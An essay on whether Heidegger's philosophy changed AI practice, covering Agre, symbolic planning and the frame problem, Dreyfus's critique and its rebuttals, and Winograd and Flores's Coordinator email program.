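# Heidegger's philosophy as an input to AI design: can outside philosophy change technical practice?

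## The question, and the Heidegger and AI needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn on philosophy since its beginnings, mostly on logic and on a picture of the mind that goes back to Descartes. In the 1920s, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger described ordinary activity, such as hammering a nail, in a way that was hard to reconcile with the Cartesian picture. His work entered the field through its critics, who from the 1960s on used his description to argue that AI researchers had misunderstood human intelligence. A few programmers and designers then tried to apply it in what they built. They have disagreed since, with philosophers and with one another, about what an outside philosophy can do for people who write programs.

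Philip Agre, who built AI programs at MIT in the 1980s and later became a social scientist, stated the disagreement most clearly. He ignored the critics at first, and concluded that they were right only when he tried to model everyday life himself. Even so, in the preface to *Computation and Human Experience* (1997), he declined to invoke Heidegger as "an exogenous authority that supplants technical methods". He wanted to expand technical practice until "the relevance of philosophical critique becomes evident as a technical matter". On this view, a mistaken idea about human beings should show up as a problem engineers already care about, such as a program that keeps failing in the same way. Agre called such a recurring difficulty an impasse, and he called technical work that includes critical reflection on itself a critical technical practice.

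Agre added in parentheses that Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher whose 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* began the quarrel, had not intended to replace technical methods either. Many AI researchers still thought they were being told how to do their work. Agre wrote that they often failed to recognize their own methods in the critics' accounts and sometimes regarded the critics as "practically insane".

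### Heidegger on everyday activity

Heidegger (1889–1976) was a central figure in twentieth-century European philosophy and a member of the Nazi Party from 1933 until the regime ended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger*, in *Being and Time* (1927) he asked what it means for something to be, starting from how people make sense of things in their daily dealings.

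When the work is going well, someone building a bookshelf attends to the shelf and hardly at all to the hammer, which the builder notices only as something to hit with. Heidegger calls this way of showing up readiness-to-hand. In *Being and Time*, he held that "the less we just stare at the hammer-Thing" and the more we use it, the more we encounter it as what it is. He thought that such use has its own kind of sight, which takes in the nails, the boards and the bench along with the hammer, because a hammer is a hammer only among other equipment and for the sake of some task.

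The builder could also weigh the hammer, measure its handle and note its position on the bench. The hammer then shows up as present-at-hand, meaning as an object with properties it would have whether or not anyone ever built a shelf. Heidegger rejected philosophers' usual view that this second way of being is the basic one and that people add usefulness to it in their minds. His objection bears directly on AI, because a programmer's natural first step is to enter the hammer as an object with a weight and a location, and then add the fact that it drives nails.

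Breakdown is an interruption of smooth use that makes the tool or the situation noticeable. William Blattner's glossary *Some Terminology in Being and Time* (2011) briefly defines the three varieties Heidegger described. The head of the hammer may come loose, so that the hammer no longer works (conspicuousness). The nails may run out, leaving the hammer useless (obtrusiveness). Or a heavy toolbox may stand where the shelf has to go, and the builder must deal with it before doing anything else (obstinacy). Heidegger insisted that a broken hammer is still a hammer, one that needs repair, and not a mere thing with altered properties. Accounts of Heidegger often lose this point by simplifying breakdown into a switch from ready-to-hand to present-at-hand. His English translators add in a note that only the missing item leaves the rest "just present-at-hand and no more". When the hammer fails,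 Heidegger wrote, the builder also notices what it was for, and with that the whole "workshop" in which the work had been going on.

That workshop is a small part of what Heidegger meant by a world, and he called the basic condition of human life being-in-the-world. The "in" means familiarity, as when people are at home in a town, rather than location, as when a hammer is in a drawer. People at home in a town know their way about and have the habits to respond to what comes up. Heidegger opposed this to Descartes's view, in which the mind is separate from a world of extended objects and has to find out about them.

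Heidegger's work is difficult to use as engineering advice. He said he was studying kinds of being, not doing psychology, so claims about what goes on in a builder's head, or in a program, are inferences by later readers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some interpreters equate his "understanding" with skillful coping, while others object that he meant a wider grasp of things in terms of their possibilities, of which skill is only the best example. The same entry counts it as a weakness that he never explained the body's role, a question that anyone building a robot has to answer.

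### Planning and world models

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the leading approach in AI was symbolic. Researchers wrote facts as expressions that a computer could manipulate by rule, and treated problem solving as a search through possible combinations. A standard example is STRIPS, a program for the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) places the program among those that search through "world models". A world model is a structure inside a system that is meant to correspond to the world outside. In STRIPS, it was a set of logical sentences about where the robot, the boxes and the other objects were.

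The program used operators to change one model into another. Each operator had a name, preconditions (the conditions under which it applied), a list of sentences to delete from the model and a list of sentences to add. To choose an operator, STRIPS compared the current model with the goal and looked for an operator that would reduce a difference between them. If that operator's preconditions did not yet hold, they became a new goal. All of this took place before the robot moved. Nilsson and Fikes strictly separated applying operators to models from executing the corresponding routines, which made the robot act. In AI, planning means computing a sequence of actions from a symbolic description of the world and then carrying it out.

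An example with three toy blocks shows how it works. Block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on a table. A robot hand that can move one block at a time must build a tower with A on B and B on C. The sequence of operators below comes from *Blocks World*, a set of Cardiff University course notes.

| Step | Requires | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | C on A, C clear, hand empty | holding C, A clear |
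| Put down C | holding C | holding C | C on table, C clear, hand empty |
| Pick up B | B on table, B clear, hand empty | B on table, B clear, hand empty | holding B |
| Stack B on C | holding B, C clear | holding B, C clear | B on C, B clear, hand empty |
| Pick up A | A on table, A clear, hand empty | A on table, A clear, hand empty | holding A |
| Stack A on B | holding A, B clear | holding A, B clear | A on B, A clear, hand empty |

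Finding these six steps is harder than it looks, because a planner that takes the two goals one at a time runs into a problem in either order. If it starts with A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to move B. If it starts with B on C, it puts B on C while C is still on A, so the block it needs next, A, is underneath both. Gerald Sussman described the puzzle in his doctoral research at MIT, and in the mid-1970s researchers responded with planners that worked on both goals together. Symbolic AI normally progressed this way, with researchers identifying a precise failure and then developing a better method.

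Researchers had a good reason to work with blocks. Terry Winograd (1973), in *Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, explained that nobody could give a program all the knowledge a person brings to a conversation, so he chose "a tiny bit of the world to talk about" and gave the program deep knowledge of that. The drawback is that the designer decides in advance what the world contains. Agre (1997), in a chapter for the collection *Bridging the Great Divide*, observed that the blocks in such demonstrations are labeled with their own names, so the program's symbols are attached to the right objects from the start and the program never has to work out which thing on the table is A.

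Planning was also a theory of how people act. The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had proposed in 1960 that human activity is organized by mental structures much like computer programs, which they called Plans. On this view, a morning in the workshop is orderly because the builder constructed a representation of it and then executed that representation. Agre thought instead that the order emerges from the builder's dealings with a familiar and mostly helpful place, and that the builder keeps deciding afresh what to do now. He granted that people use plans, but as one resource among others.

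Agre took from Heidegger an explanation of why the planning view seems so natural. People notice trouble and overlook activity that goes smoothly. A builder describing the day will mention the loose hammer head but leave out several hundred uneventful blows, and anyone who theorizes from such stories will conclude that life is a series of problems that call for thought. Agre did not claim to have proved this. "Perhaps we should treat it as a just-so story," he wrote, and he valued it for the technical difficulties it might lead researchers to notice.

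### The frame problem

Most actions leave most things unchanged, but a logical description has to state this explicitly. If the hand picks up block B, a person assumes that block A has not changed color, but this does not follow from a sentence that describes only what happens to B. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. The obvious remedy is to write a sentence, called a frame axiom, for each property that each action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties require nearly M × N of these sentences. Nilsson and Fikes avoided writing them by having each operator list what it changes and having the program assume that everything else stays the same. Logicians later found more general solutions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* the technical problem is more or less solved. By then, philosophers were also using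 the name for a larger problem, which is how a robot can tell which of its many stored facts have changed, or bear on what it is doing, without checking them all. For example, when a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard with a spoon resting in the cup, the spoon's location also changes, but the teapot's location and the date do not. A list of the facts that matter for lifting cups does not solve the problem, because what matters depends on whether the robot is making tea or cleaning the cupboard.

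In a letter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, McCarthy (1985) asked people to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he considered essentially solved, and to invent another name for the general one. But in arguments about Heidegger, "the frame problem" still nearly always means the problem of relevance, so an engineer who replies that logicians have dealt with it is talking about the narrow problem.

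### What philosophy might do for a designer

Few people in AI objected to philosophy as such. McCarthy, who did more than anyone to base the field on logic, argued in *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?* (1996) that a robot with human-level intelligence would need a general view of the world in which to organize facts. He therefore thought AI needed many ideas that only philosophers had studied, though he found some approaches to philosophy helpful and others not. It is harder to say what sort of help to expect. There are at least four possibilities, and people who argue about Heidegger's influence often switch between them.

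People can treat a philosophy as an authority that settles questions. Someone might argue, for example, that because Heidegger showed that skilled people do not consult a model of the world, researchers should stop building programs that do. The argument is only as good as the philosophy, and engineers who do not accept the philosophy have no reason to listen. Agre recalled the bad will he caused by pressing Heidegger on unwilling colleagues, and he came to regard the appeal to an outside authority as "essentially destructive".

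Diagnosis is less demanding for engineers, who can compare the philosopher's explanation of why a method is stuck with the trouble they are having. Agre claimed that AI had run into impasses that philosophical methods "both predict and explain". The prediction is more valuable, since almost any philosophy can be used to explain an impasse afterwards. He also allowed that researchers may overlook a predicted impasse because vague language or a convenient choice of experiment hides it. This surely happens at times, but a critic who invokes it too often makes the diagnosis impossible to refute.

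Philosophy can also supply a constraint, either a requirement that a design must meet or a claim that a scientist can test, without specifying how. A toolmaker might require that a practiced user of a new tool be able to attend to the task and forget the tool. The design could meet this requirement with or without a world model. But the toolmaker needs a way to measure where the user's attention goes, and Heidegger offered none, so much of the work is making the requirement measurable.

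Philosophy can also give programmers a different vocabulary. A programmer who thinks of a hammer as something to hit with may try data structures that would not occur to one who thinks of it as an object with coordinates. Agre made this modest case for Heidegger in his introduction, where he wrote that better descriptions of everyday life "do not disprove technical ideas" but do "motivate different intuitions". A metaphor can be useful even if the philosophy behind it is false. But it is very hard to show that the metaphor, rather than the programmer's ordinary ingenuity, produced the design.

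### What would count as a change in practice

When a designer who has read Heidegger announces a program that has no plans, a skeptic can reply that it does plan. Agre often met this reply, and he attributed it to the broad use of the word "planning", which technically refers to a limited family of algorithms but can also describe any orderly behavior. Miller, Galanter and Pribram had defined a Plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism" that can control the order of a sequence of operations, which excludes very little. AI researchers could therefore conclude that any new program was nothing new. Designers can be just as loose with Heidegger's term "ready-to-hand" by applying it to an ordinary lookup table.

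We can look past differences in vocabulary by describing what the machine stores and computes, then looking for a difference in what it does. A block-stacking program might keep no list of six steps and instead choose each move by looking at the table again. If someone waits until C is on the table and then slips it back onto A, this program lifts C off a second time. A program that runs through its stored list without checking the table stacks B on C as before and fails when it reaches for A. The difference is real, but the comparison is with a crude planner. The Stanford Research Institute group soon added a component that monitored execution and let the robot respond to surprises. A fair test compares the new design with the best version of the old one, on tasks that the new design's creator did not pick to suit it.

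Technical practice changes when other people start building differently or judging results by different standards, so one original program is not enough. The most telling cases would be engineers who have no interest in the philosophy but adopt the technique because it solves a problem they have. Agre's list of what he hoped to change included the field's criteria of evaluation as well as its methods and metaphors. Citations are weak evidence of such change, because a paper can be famous among people who go on working as they did before.

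A field may also drop a method for reasons unrelated to the method's critics, such as faster computers, more data or a change in what funders want. The critics may feel vindicated when the method is replaced, even if their philosophical arguments played no part. To give Heidegger some of the credit for a change, we would want a record of design decisions that someone made because of him, as well as evidence of what others were doing at the time. If engineers who had never read *Being and Time* arrived at the same design in the same years, the philosophy was at most one route to it.

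## Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI from outside the field

Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT when he became AI's best-known critic. His brother Stuart worked with computers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and according to Brey (2001) this connection led RAND to ask Dreyfus to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Paul Armer of RAND had expected an impartial assessor. The Wikipedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* recounts that Armer held back the hostile paper he received, then decided that disliking its conclusion didn't justify withholding it.

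Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, began with Simon's 1957 predictions that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. By 1965, the chess program that Simon had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus found that researchers in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had all succeeded quickly with simple tasks and then stalled. He compared them to alchemists who, having distilled mercury from what looked like dirt, spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

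Dreyfus's bibliography does not include Heidegger. He relied mostly on Pascal, Wittgenstein, Gestalt psychology and the AI researchers' own publications. His main example was the record of a chess player thinking aloud, who notices that an opposing rook is undefended and then works through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it. But he asked how the player had noticed the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions per move, so Dreyfus thought it impossible that the player had found the rook by checking every piece. He concluded that the player's awareness of the rest of the board, at the edge of attention, had made that area look promising, and the player had "zeroed in" on it. He called this ability fringe consciousness. He held that people,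 unlike digital computers, can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, and can tolerate ambiguity by making a concept only as precise as the task requires.

Dreyfus anticipated the reply that the player searches unconsciously, and asked why, in that case, the player switches to slow, conscious search just after spotting the rook. This point is weaker than it looks, because chess programs of the 1960s already used a quick routine to pick plausible moves and a slower one to examine them, since examining every move carefully would have taken too long.

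### The four assumptions

Researchers remained optimistic despite their setbacks, and Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, tried to explain why. He attributed four assumptions to them.

The biological assumption is that at some level the brain works by discrete operations, like a set of on/off switches. Dreyfus argued against it from neurophysiology, without appealing to skill. Although a neuron either fires or does not, the brain is working as an analogue device if the rate of firing carries the information. An analogue device represents quantities by continuous physical magnitudes, as a slide rule does. He considered this a matter for experiment. He also pointed out that even a digital brain might be an enormous network of randomly connected neurons. A programmer could simulate such a network, but the program would not contain the rules of thumb that Simon was looking for.

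According to the psychological assumption, the mind operates on bits of information by formal rules, whatever the brain's hardware is like. Dreyfus replied that a process can fit a rule without anything following the rule, just as planets stay in their orbits without solving differential equations. He also questioned Newell and Simon's evidence, which came from comparing what a person said while solving a logic problem with the steps of their program, the General Problem Solver. They reported five discrepancies. In one, the person went back and corrected an earlier step, and Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in the program corresponded to this. Dreyfus thought they had no right to announce general laws of thought while such exceptions remained unexplained. That is a reasonable objection to a psychological theory, but it does not affect an engineer who will accept any method that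 solves the problem.

Such an engineer still needs the epistemological assumption, which is that all knowledge can be expressed in logical relations. Dreyfus traced this idea to Plato, who denied that cooks working by taste and intuition had knowledge at all. Aristotle replied that no formula settles how far a person may go wrong before deserving blame, and that someone has to judge the particular case. The argument from skill is that practice always involves such judgment. If a recipe calls for enough salt, a cook can follow a second rule that defines "enough", but will still have to use judgment when the tomatoes are unusually sweet. An engineer can answer that the regress of rules ends in the machine, since circuits carry out basic instructions without further rules. Dreyfus therefore has to argue that no finite set of rules will cover the situations a cook handles, which is harder to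 establish.

Dreyfus accepted that a computer could in principle solve the equations describing the physics of a brain. But he thought this would simulate the brain's chemistry, not how it handles information. In any case, nobody knew the equations, and solving them would have taken far too long.

The ontological assumption, the closest of the four to Heidegger's concerns, is that the world consists of facts that are logically independent of one another. Dreyfus's best illustration, from the 1965 report, is a bet on a horse race. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. A program can never finish checking every factor that could matter, but if it checks only a fixed list, it will sometimes miss the decisive one. Dreyfus explained in 1972 that people escape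 this dilemma because they experience things "as already interrelated and full of meaning", rather than searching a stock of neutral facts. This background understanding is what Heidegger called familiarity with a world. Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus held that it comes partly from having a body that can deal with its surroundings.

Dreyfus raised the problem of relevance four years before McCarthy and Hayes named the frame problem. He could also cite Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT. Minsky estimated in 1968 that great intelligence would require a million facts, and admitted that the programs of the time would "bog down inexorably" as their files grew. People cope without searching a list of facts, but this does not show that every program that starts from separate facts must fail.

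### What Dreyfus predicted and what he argued in principle

Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and said how far digital computers would get in each.

| Area | His examples | His forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Memorizing nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Programmed early |
| Non-formal | Translation in context, riddles, recognizing varied and distorted patterns | Out of reach | Neural networks on digital computers translate and recognize such patterns well |
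| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, theorems with a known proof procedure | Programmable, with more progress to come | Progress continued |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Possible only to a small extent | Computers outplay every human at chess and go, and prove important new theorems |

Dreyfus was right about Simon's deadlines. In 1967 no computer was close to the world chess title or had proved an important new theorem. He also doubted Minsky's forecast that researchers would substantially solve the problem of AI within a generation, and that forecast failed too. But he was wrong about how far digital computers could go. In 1965 he wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", although he regarded the obstacle in chess as practical. In 1972 he observed that the best program had stopped improving at the level of a modest club player,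 and he said this was to be expected given the limitations of digital computers. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Dreyfus claimed less about what is possible in principle than the title of his book suggests. He saw no reason why someone could not build an artificial agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being. In a letter answering a review by the philosopher Bernard Williams, he wrote that cataloguing AI's failures "does not prove the impossibility of intelligent machines". He thought optimists still had to show how a program could either represent the human context or do without it.

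Dreyfus often wrote about digital computers in general, but most of his reasons concern programs made of explicit facts and rules, so it is hard to say which machines his argument covers. Over time he focused more on these programs. He and his brother distinguished researchers who used symbols and logic from those who simulated neurons and studied learning. In his new introduction to the reissued book, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he called the symbolic approach a dead end but granted that nobody had proved it impossible. His 1998 lecture was titled *Why Symbolic AI Failed*.

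Today's neural networks refute the broad claim, because they run on digital computers. They fit the narrow claim better, since nobody wrote down the rules by which they translate, and Dreyfus had said in 1972 that a simulated network would be a different kind of program from Simon's. But chess counts against the narrow claim. Deep Blue's programmers gave it explicit rules for evaluating positions, and it won by counting out alternatives on an enormous scale. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) later combined a neural network that picks out promising moves with a search that tests them. Dreyfus had found a similar division of labor in human players, but both parts of AlphaZero run on digital machines.

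### The engineers' replies

In 1966 RAND held a meeting of computer scientists, who discussed Dreyfus's report among other topics. As Dreyfus later quoted the transcript, speakers called the report "sinister", "dishonest" and "hilariously funny". J. C. R. Licklider, then at IBM, supported Dreyfus's recommendation that people and computers work together. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, protested that it was unprincipled to credit Dreyfus with any good at all.

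Two years later, Papert (1968) put his objections in writing in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He insisted that he was disputing Dreyfus's arguments, not his conclusions, which he said his Aunt Agatha held just as firmly. He objected first to the appeal to how thinking feels. A chess player's experience might pose a problem for a neurologist, he wrote, but it was "quite irrelevant to the engineer", who is free to get the same result in some other way.

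Seymour Papert named two of Dreyfus's mistakes, one of which is the "superhuman human fallacy" of holding machines to a standard that people do not meet. A program at the racetrack will sometimes overlook the decisive fact, but so will nearly every human bettor. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine must fail where people succeed, but it does not explain why people do as well as they do with so little checking.

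The "unthinkable fallacy" is the mistake of concluding that no procedure exists because one cannot imagine it. Dreyfus had argued that when the meaning of each word depends on the others, a computer goes in a circle, because it must settle every word before it can settle any. Papert replied with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither unknown can be found before the other, but a schoolchild can solve for both. The example shows that mutual dependence need not be a vicious circle. However, the equations already specify which quantities matter, while a translator has to work out which parts of the context bear on a word.

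Papert's memo closely fits Agre's remark that AI researchers often failed to recognize their own methods in the critics' accounts. Dreyfus wrote as though a computer had to look through a long list item by item. Programmers already had several ways to avoid this, the simplest of which was to keep the list in order, like a telephone directory. Dreyfus also explained the success of checkers programs by saying that one can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at about seven, so looking twenty moves ahead would mean examining 7²⁰, or roughly 80 million billion, sequences. A computer examining a million of them per second would need about 2,500 years. Papert complained that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". The mistake mattered because Dreyfus used the claim to explain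 why checkers was programmable and chess was not.

Papert also used a chess match against Dreyfus. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". While a later article of his was in press, Papert arranged for him to play MacHack, Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his 1965 sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus objected that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. He was right about that sentence, but elsewhere in the same report he had said the boundary was near.

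Papert had the stronger case in the dispute over Simon's honesty. Dreyfus had accused Simon of keeping silent about the difficulties of computer chess in a 1962 article on finding winning combinations. Papert pointed out that the article was about rules for human players, and that four months later Newell published a frank description of existing chess programs as mediocre. Papert was less hostile to the philosophers than to Dreyfus. He thought Merleau-Ponty's criticism of crude behaviorism could have given some naive AI enthusiasts pause, but denied that computers had to conform to the crude models Merleau-Ponty attacked.

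John McCarthy objected to the Dreyfus brothers' choice of evidence. In *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986), he called their history of the field roughly correct as far as it went, but noted that it left out his own research program of giving computers common sense through logic. He had considered this program difficult since proposing it in 1958, so slow progress did not count against it as it did against Simon's forecasts. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* later published *What Computers Still Can't Do: five reviews and a response* (1996), a symposium on the new edition of Dreyfus's book. McCarthy's review again defended the logic-based approach and asked how Dreyfus could know it had stalled when he showed little knowledge of its recent literature. Other reviewers were more sympathetic. In *Embedded or embodied?* (1996), the sociologist Harry Collins accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions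 but found three faults in the book.

Many of these replies rested on a demand that the critic produce something better. Papert wrote that mathematical analysis and careful experiments would reveal how chess and checkers differ, and that Dreyfus had contributed neither. Dreyfus did recommend that, in the short run, computers do the counting out for people who had already zeroed in, and he hoped for machines in the long run that were not digital. Neither proposal explained how to write a better program for an existing computer. But a critic can identify a real difficulty without being able to remove it, and Agre later examined the assumptions behind the demand for alternatives.

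### Did Dreyfus claim authority over engineers?

In his 1972 book, Dreyfus wrote that he was criticizing the philosophical assumptions of Simon, Minsky and their colleagues, "not their technical work", though people often describe him as a philosopher who told engineers how to do their work. He praised their contributions to computer science, such as list structures. His arguments mostly fit his own description. He did not ask anyone to give up a method because Heidegger had refuted it, and much of his case rests on the researchers' published results. Anthony Oettinger, who had built one of the first mechanical dictionaries for translation, wrote the book's preface. Dreyfus even listed Papert among the readers who had helped him remove mistakes.

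But in 1965 Dreyfus had also told researchers what to work on. He said they could do nothing directly toward building intelligent machines with the computers they had. And he made technical claims on philosophical grounds. He wrote, for example, that a computer could not interpret a line drawing of a transparent cube as facing first one way and then the other, because for a computer every point in the figure is equally explicit. Papert replied that an existing MIT program by Adolfo Guzman could easily be adapted to do it. Engineers could test Dreyfus's claim with their own methods, so it was not an appeal to exogenous authority. That label fits his advice about research better than it fits his arguments.

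### What changed in the laboratories

Several of the projects that Dreyfus criticized ended, but for reasons that had little to do with him. Oettinger's group at Harvard dropped its work on Russian to concentrate on English syntax before the RAND report appeared. In 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences compared machine translations with human ones and reported that there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. Newell and his colleague George Ernst retired the General Problem Solver in 1967. They mentioned conceptual difficulties, but also that the program took up too much of the computer's memory.

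Dreyfus claimed that his criticism led directly to one chess program, MacHack. He wrote that AI workers, embarrassed by his exposure of their results, "finally produced a reasonably competent program." He offered no testimony from Richard Greenblatt, MacHack's lead developer. If Dreyfus was right, his criticism spurred researchers to improve a kind of program he considered a dead end.

The evidence that Dreyfus influenced individuals is better. Terry Winograd, who had written a program that could converse about toy blocks, took part in discussions with Dreyfus in Berkeley in the 1970s and later turned from AI to designing software for people at work. Agre also came to agree with the critics. Both were experienced programmers who had met the difficulties in their own work, and neither could find a description in Dreyfus's books of what to build instead.

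## Winograd and Flores: from Heidegger to an office program

Terry Winograd wrote the program SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970, and for several years it was the best evidence that a computer could understand English. A user typed sentences about colored blocks and pyramids on a simulated table, and SHRDLU replied or moved the blocks with a simulated hand. If the user asked it to pick up a big red block, the program first analyzed the grammar of the sentence. It then converted "a big red block" into a procedure that searched the stored facts for an object that was a block, red and big. If something stood on top of that object, clearing it off became a new goal. SHRDLU kept a record of its goals, so it could explain why it had moved something, and if the user kept asking why, it eventually answered that the user had told it to.

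SHRDLU could do this because Winograd had defined in advance everything in its toy world. In the 1970s, he and Daniel Bobrow of Xerox designed KRL, a language for representing knowledge about larger subjects. After this work and his discussions with Dreyfus, Winograd came to believe that adding knowledge would not remove the difficulty.

In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores describe someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. The person hears that there is, cannot find it, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but no use to a thirsty person. A programmer could define "water" to exclude the water in vegetables, but that definition would fail if the person wanted to know what was making the refrigerator damp. What counts as water depends on the concern behind the question, and nobody can list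 all such concerns beforehand.

### What the book took from its sources

Flores came to the subject from management. He had been a minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile and a political prisoner after the 1973 coup. He later wrote a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley on communication in offices. He and Winograd opposed what they called the rationalistic tradition. *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* (Flores, Graves and colleagues, 1988) describes it as the attitude that people can observe an objective world neutrally and characterize it fully in symbols.

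Winograd and Flores took from Heidegger the idea of thrownness, that people always find themselves in the middle of a situation. Their example is a person chairing a difficult meeting. The chair can't stop to work out the best move, because saying nothing also affects the meeting. The chair also has no stable picture of what is going on, since any account of it is an interpretation that others may dispute. The chair has no list of alternatives, so software that helps managers choose from one is of little use.

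They also turned Heidegger's account of breakdown into a design principle: a designer should find out where people's work keeps getting interrupted, then prepare ways to avoid or cope with the interruptions. But Flores and colleagues stretched the term to include a friend knocking at the door or a useful stray thought, as well as a pen running out of ink. Heidegger's three kinds of breakdown were all ways for equipment to fail or get in the way. A definition that covers any interruption, welcome or not, gives a designer much less guidance. Agre complained about a similarly elastic use of "planning" in AI.

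Humberto Maturana, a Chilean biologist, reached a similar view of knowledge by studying nervous systems. He had helped discover nerve fibers in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving spots. Maturana held that when an observer says the frog represents a fly, the representation belongs to the observer's description. The frog simply has a nervous system, shaped by its history, that makes it strike when such a spot appears. He called this fit between an organism and its surroundings structural coupling. Winograd and Flores concluded that effective action does not require an inner model of the world, though the frog example supports this only for some effective action.

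Winograd and Flores got their list of things for a program to keep track of from speech-act theory, not from Heidegger or Maturana. The British philosopher J. L. Austin began the theory by observing that people often do things by speaking. Someone who says "I promise" is making a promise, not describing one. The American philosopher John Searle later sorted such acts into five kinds, which Winograd (1987) sets out in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*. Assertives commit the speaker to the truth of something, and commissives, such as promises, commit the speaker to doing something. Directives, such as requests, try to get the hearer to do something. Declarations make something so, as when an official pronounces a couple married. Expressives, such as apologies, convey a feeling.

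Winograd and Flores used this theory to argue that computers cannot understand language, because speaking involves taking on commitments and a machine cannot be responsible for keeping them. An airline's computer can confirm a seat, but the airline owes the passenger that seat. This point about responsibility holds however good the machine's answers become. But they also concluded that nobody could program a computer to behave intelligently, and they were wrong. Today's language models usually understand what a thirsty person means by asking about water in the refrigerator, although nobody gave them a list of concerns.

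If conversation consists largely of people making commitments to one another, a program can help by recording who has promised what, without understanding what they say. The blog post *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?* (2017) reproduces a passage in which Winograd and Flores say that people create computers in conversation "when they cope with and anticipate breakdown". In an office, the breakdown that most concerned Winograd and Flores was losing track of a promise. They also complained that existing designs treated knowledge as a stock of facts and communication as the transfer of information.

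### How The Coordinator worked

Action Technologies, a company Flores founded, sold The Coordinator for IBM-compatible personal computers. The program sent and received email, but it had no general command for starting a new message. The user had to choose between making a request, making an offer and opening a "conversation for possibilities", in which people could speculate without being expected to promise anything.

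A request began a "conversation for action", which Winograd and Flores drew as a diagram of numbered states joined by speech acts. In the table, person A makes the request and person B receives it.

| State | Situation | Main moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody has asked for anything | A makes a request (2) |
| 2 | A is waiting for an answer | B promises (3), counter-offers (6) or declines (8); A withdraws the request (8) |
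| 3 | B has promised | B reports completion (4) or backs out (7); A cancels (9) |
| 4 | B has reported that the work is done | A declares satisfaction (5) or rejects the report (3) |
| 5 | A is satisfied | None: the conversation is complete |
| 6 | B has offered different terms | A accepts (3), makes another counter-offer (2) or ends the conversation (8) |
| 7, 8, 9 | The conversation has ended without A's getting what was asked for | None |

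Suppose Ana needs a financial report for a meeting on Thursday. She selects "Request" and names Ben as the recipient. She adds a short heading and a keyword that groups the message with others on the same subject. The program displays the prompt "What is your request?" She can type anything, because the program does not interpret it. She can then enter three dates. She asks Ben to respond by Monday, which leaves her time to get the figures elsewhere, and to finish by Wednesday. She also sets an alert for Tuesday. The conversation is now in state 2.

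When Ben selects "Answer", a menu lets him promise, counter-offer, decline or report that he has already done the work. He can also acknowledge the request, write a free-form note, send an interim report, or commit to deciding by a certain day, but these four choices leave the state unchanged. He chooses "Counter-offer", and the program starts his message with "No; I counter-offer". He offers a summary on Wednesday and the full report a week later. This puts the conversation in state 6, and Ana's acceptance moves it to state 3.

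Ben has made a promise, so the next time he answers, the menu no longer includes "Decline". He can report completion or cancel, with or without making a new promise. On Wednesday he sends the summary and reports completion, which moves the conversation to state 4. Ana sees that one branch's figures are missing and rejects the report, so the conversation returns to state 3. Ben adds the figures and reports completion again. Ana declares herself satisfied, which moves the conversation to state 5, and it disappears from the program's normal display of open conversations.

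The program contained no information about finance and could not check whether Ben had done the work. Winograd explained that the diagram represents what the two people have publicly said, not what is in their minds. The Coordinator helped when a user had dozens of open conversations and wanted to know what to do next. It could list everything the user had promised and, separately, everything waiting for the user's reply. Ordinary mail programs treated each message as a separate item and could not make such lists.

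Winograd's rule was to let people interpret the language and have the program handle only what they explicitly declared. This reversed his approach in SHRDLU and is the best evidence that his philosophical change of mind affected a design. The evidence isn't conclusive, because even an engineer in the 1980s who had never heard of Heidegger had good practical reasons not to make an office program interpret English. The decision to organize mail around promises is harder to explain without philosophical theory, but the relevant theory was Searle's rather than Heidegger's.

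The Coordinator made users stop and classify a message before writing it, which fits Heidegger badly. His builder hammers without thinking about the hammer, and Winograd and Flores wanted tools that let people work the same way. Flores and colleagues defended the interruption as coaching, because it made people ask what they were trying to do. They expected users to acquire a "new common sense" about work and to apply it even away from the computer. That may be good training, but it works by drawing attention to something people normally do without noticing.

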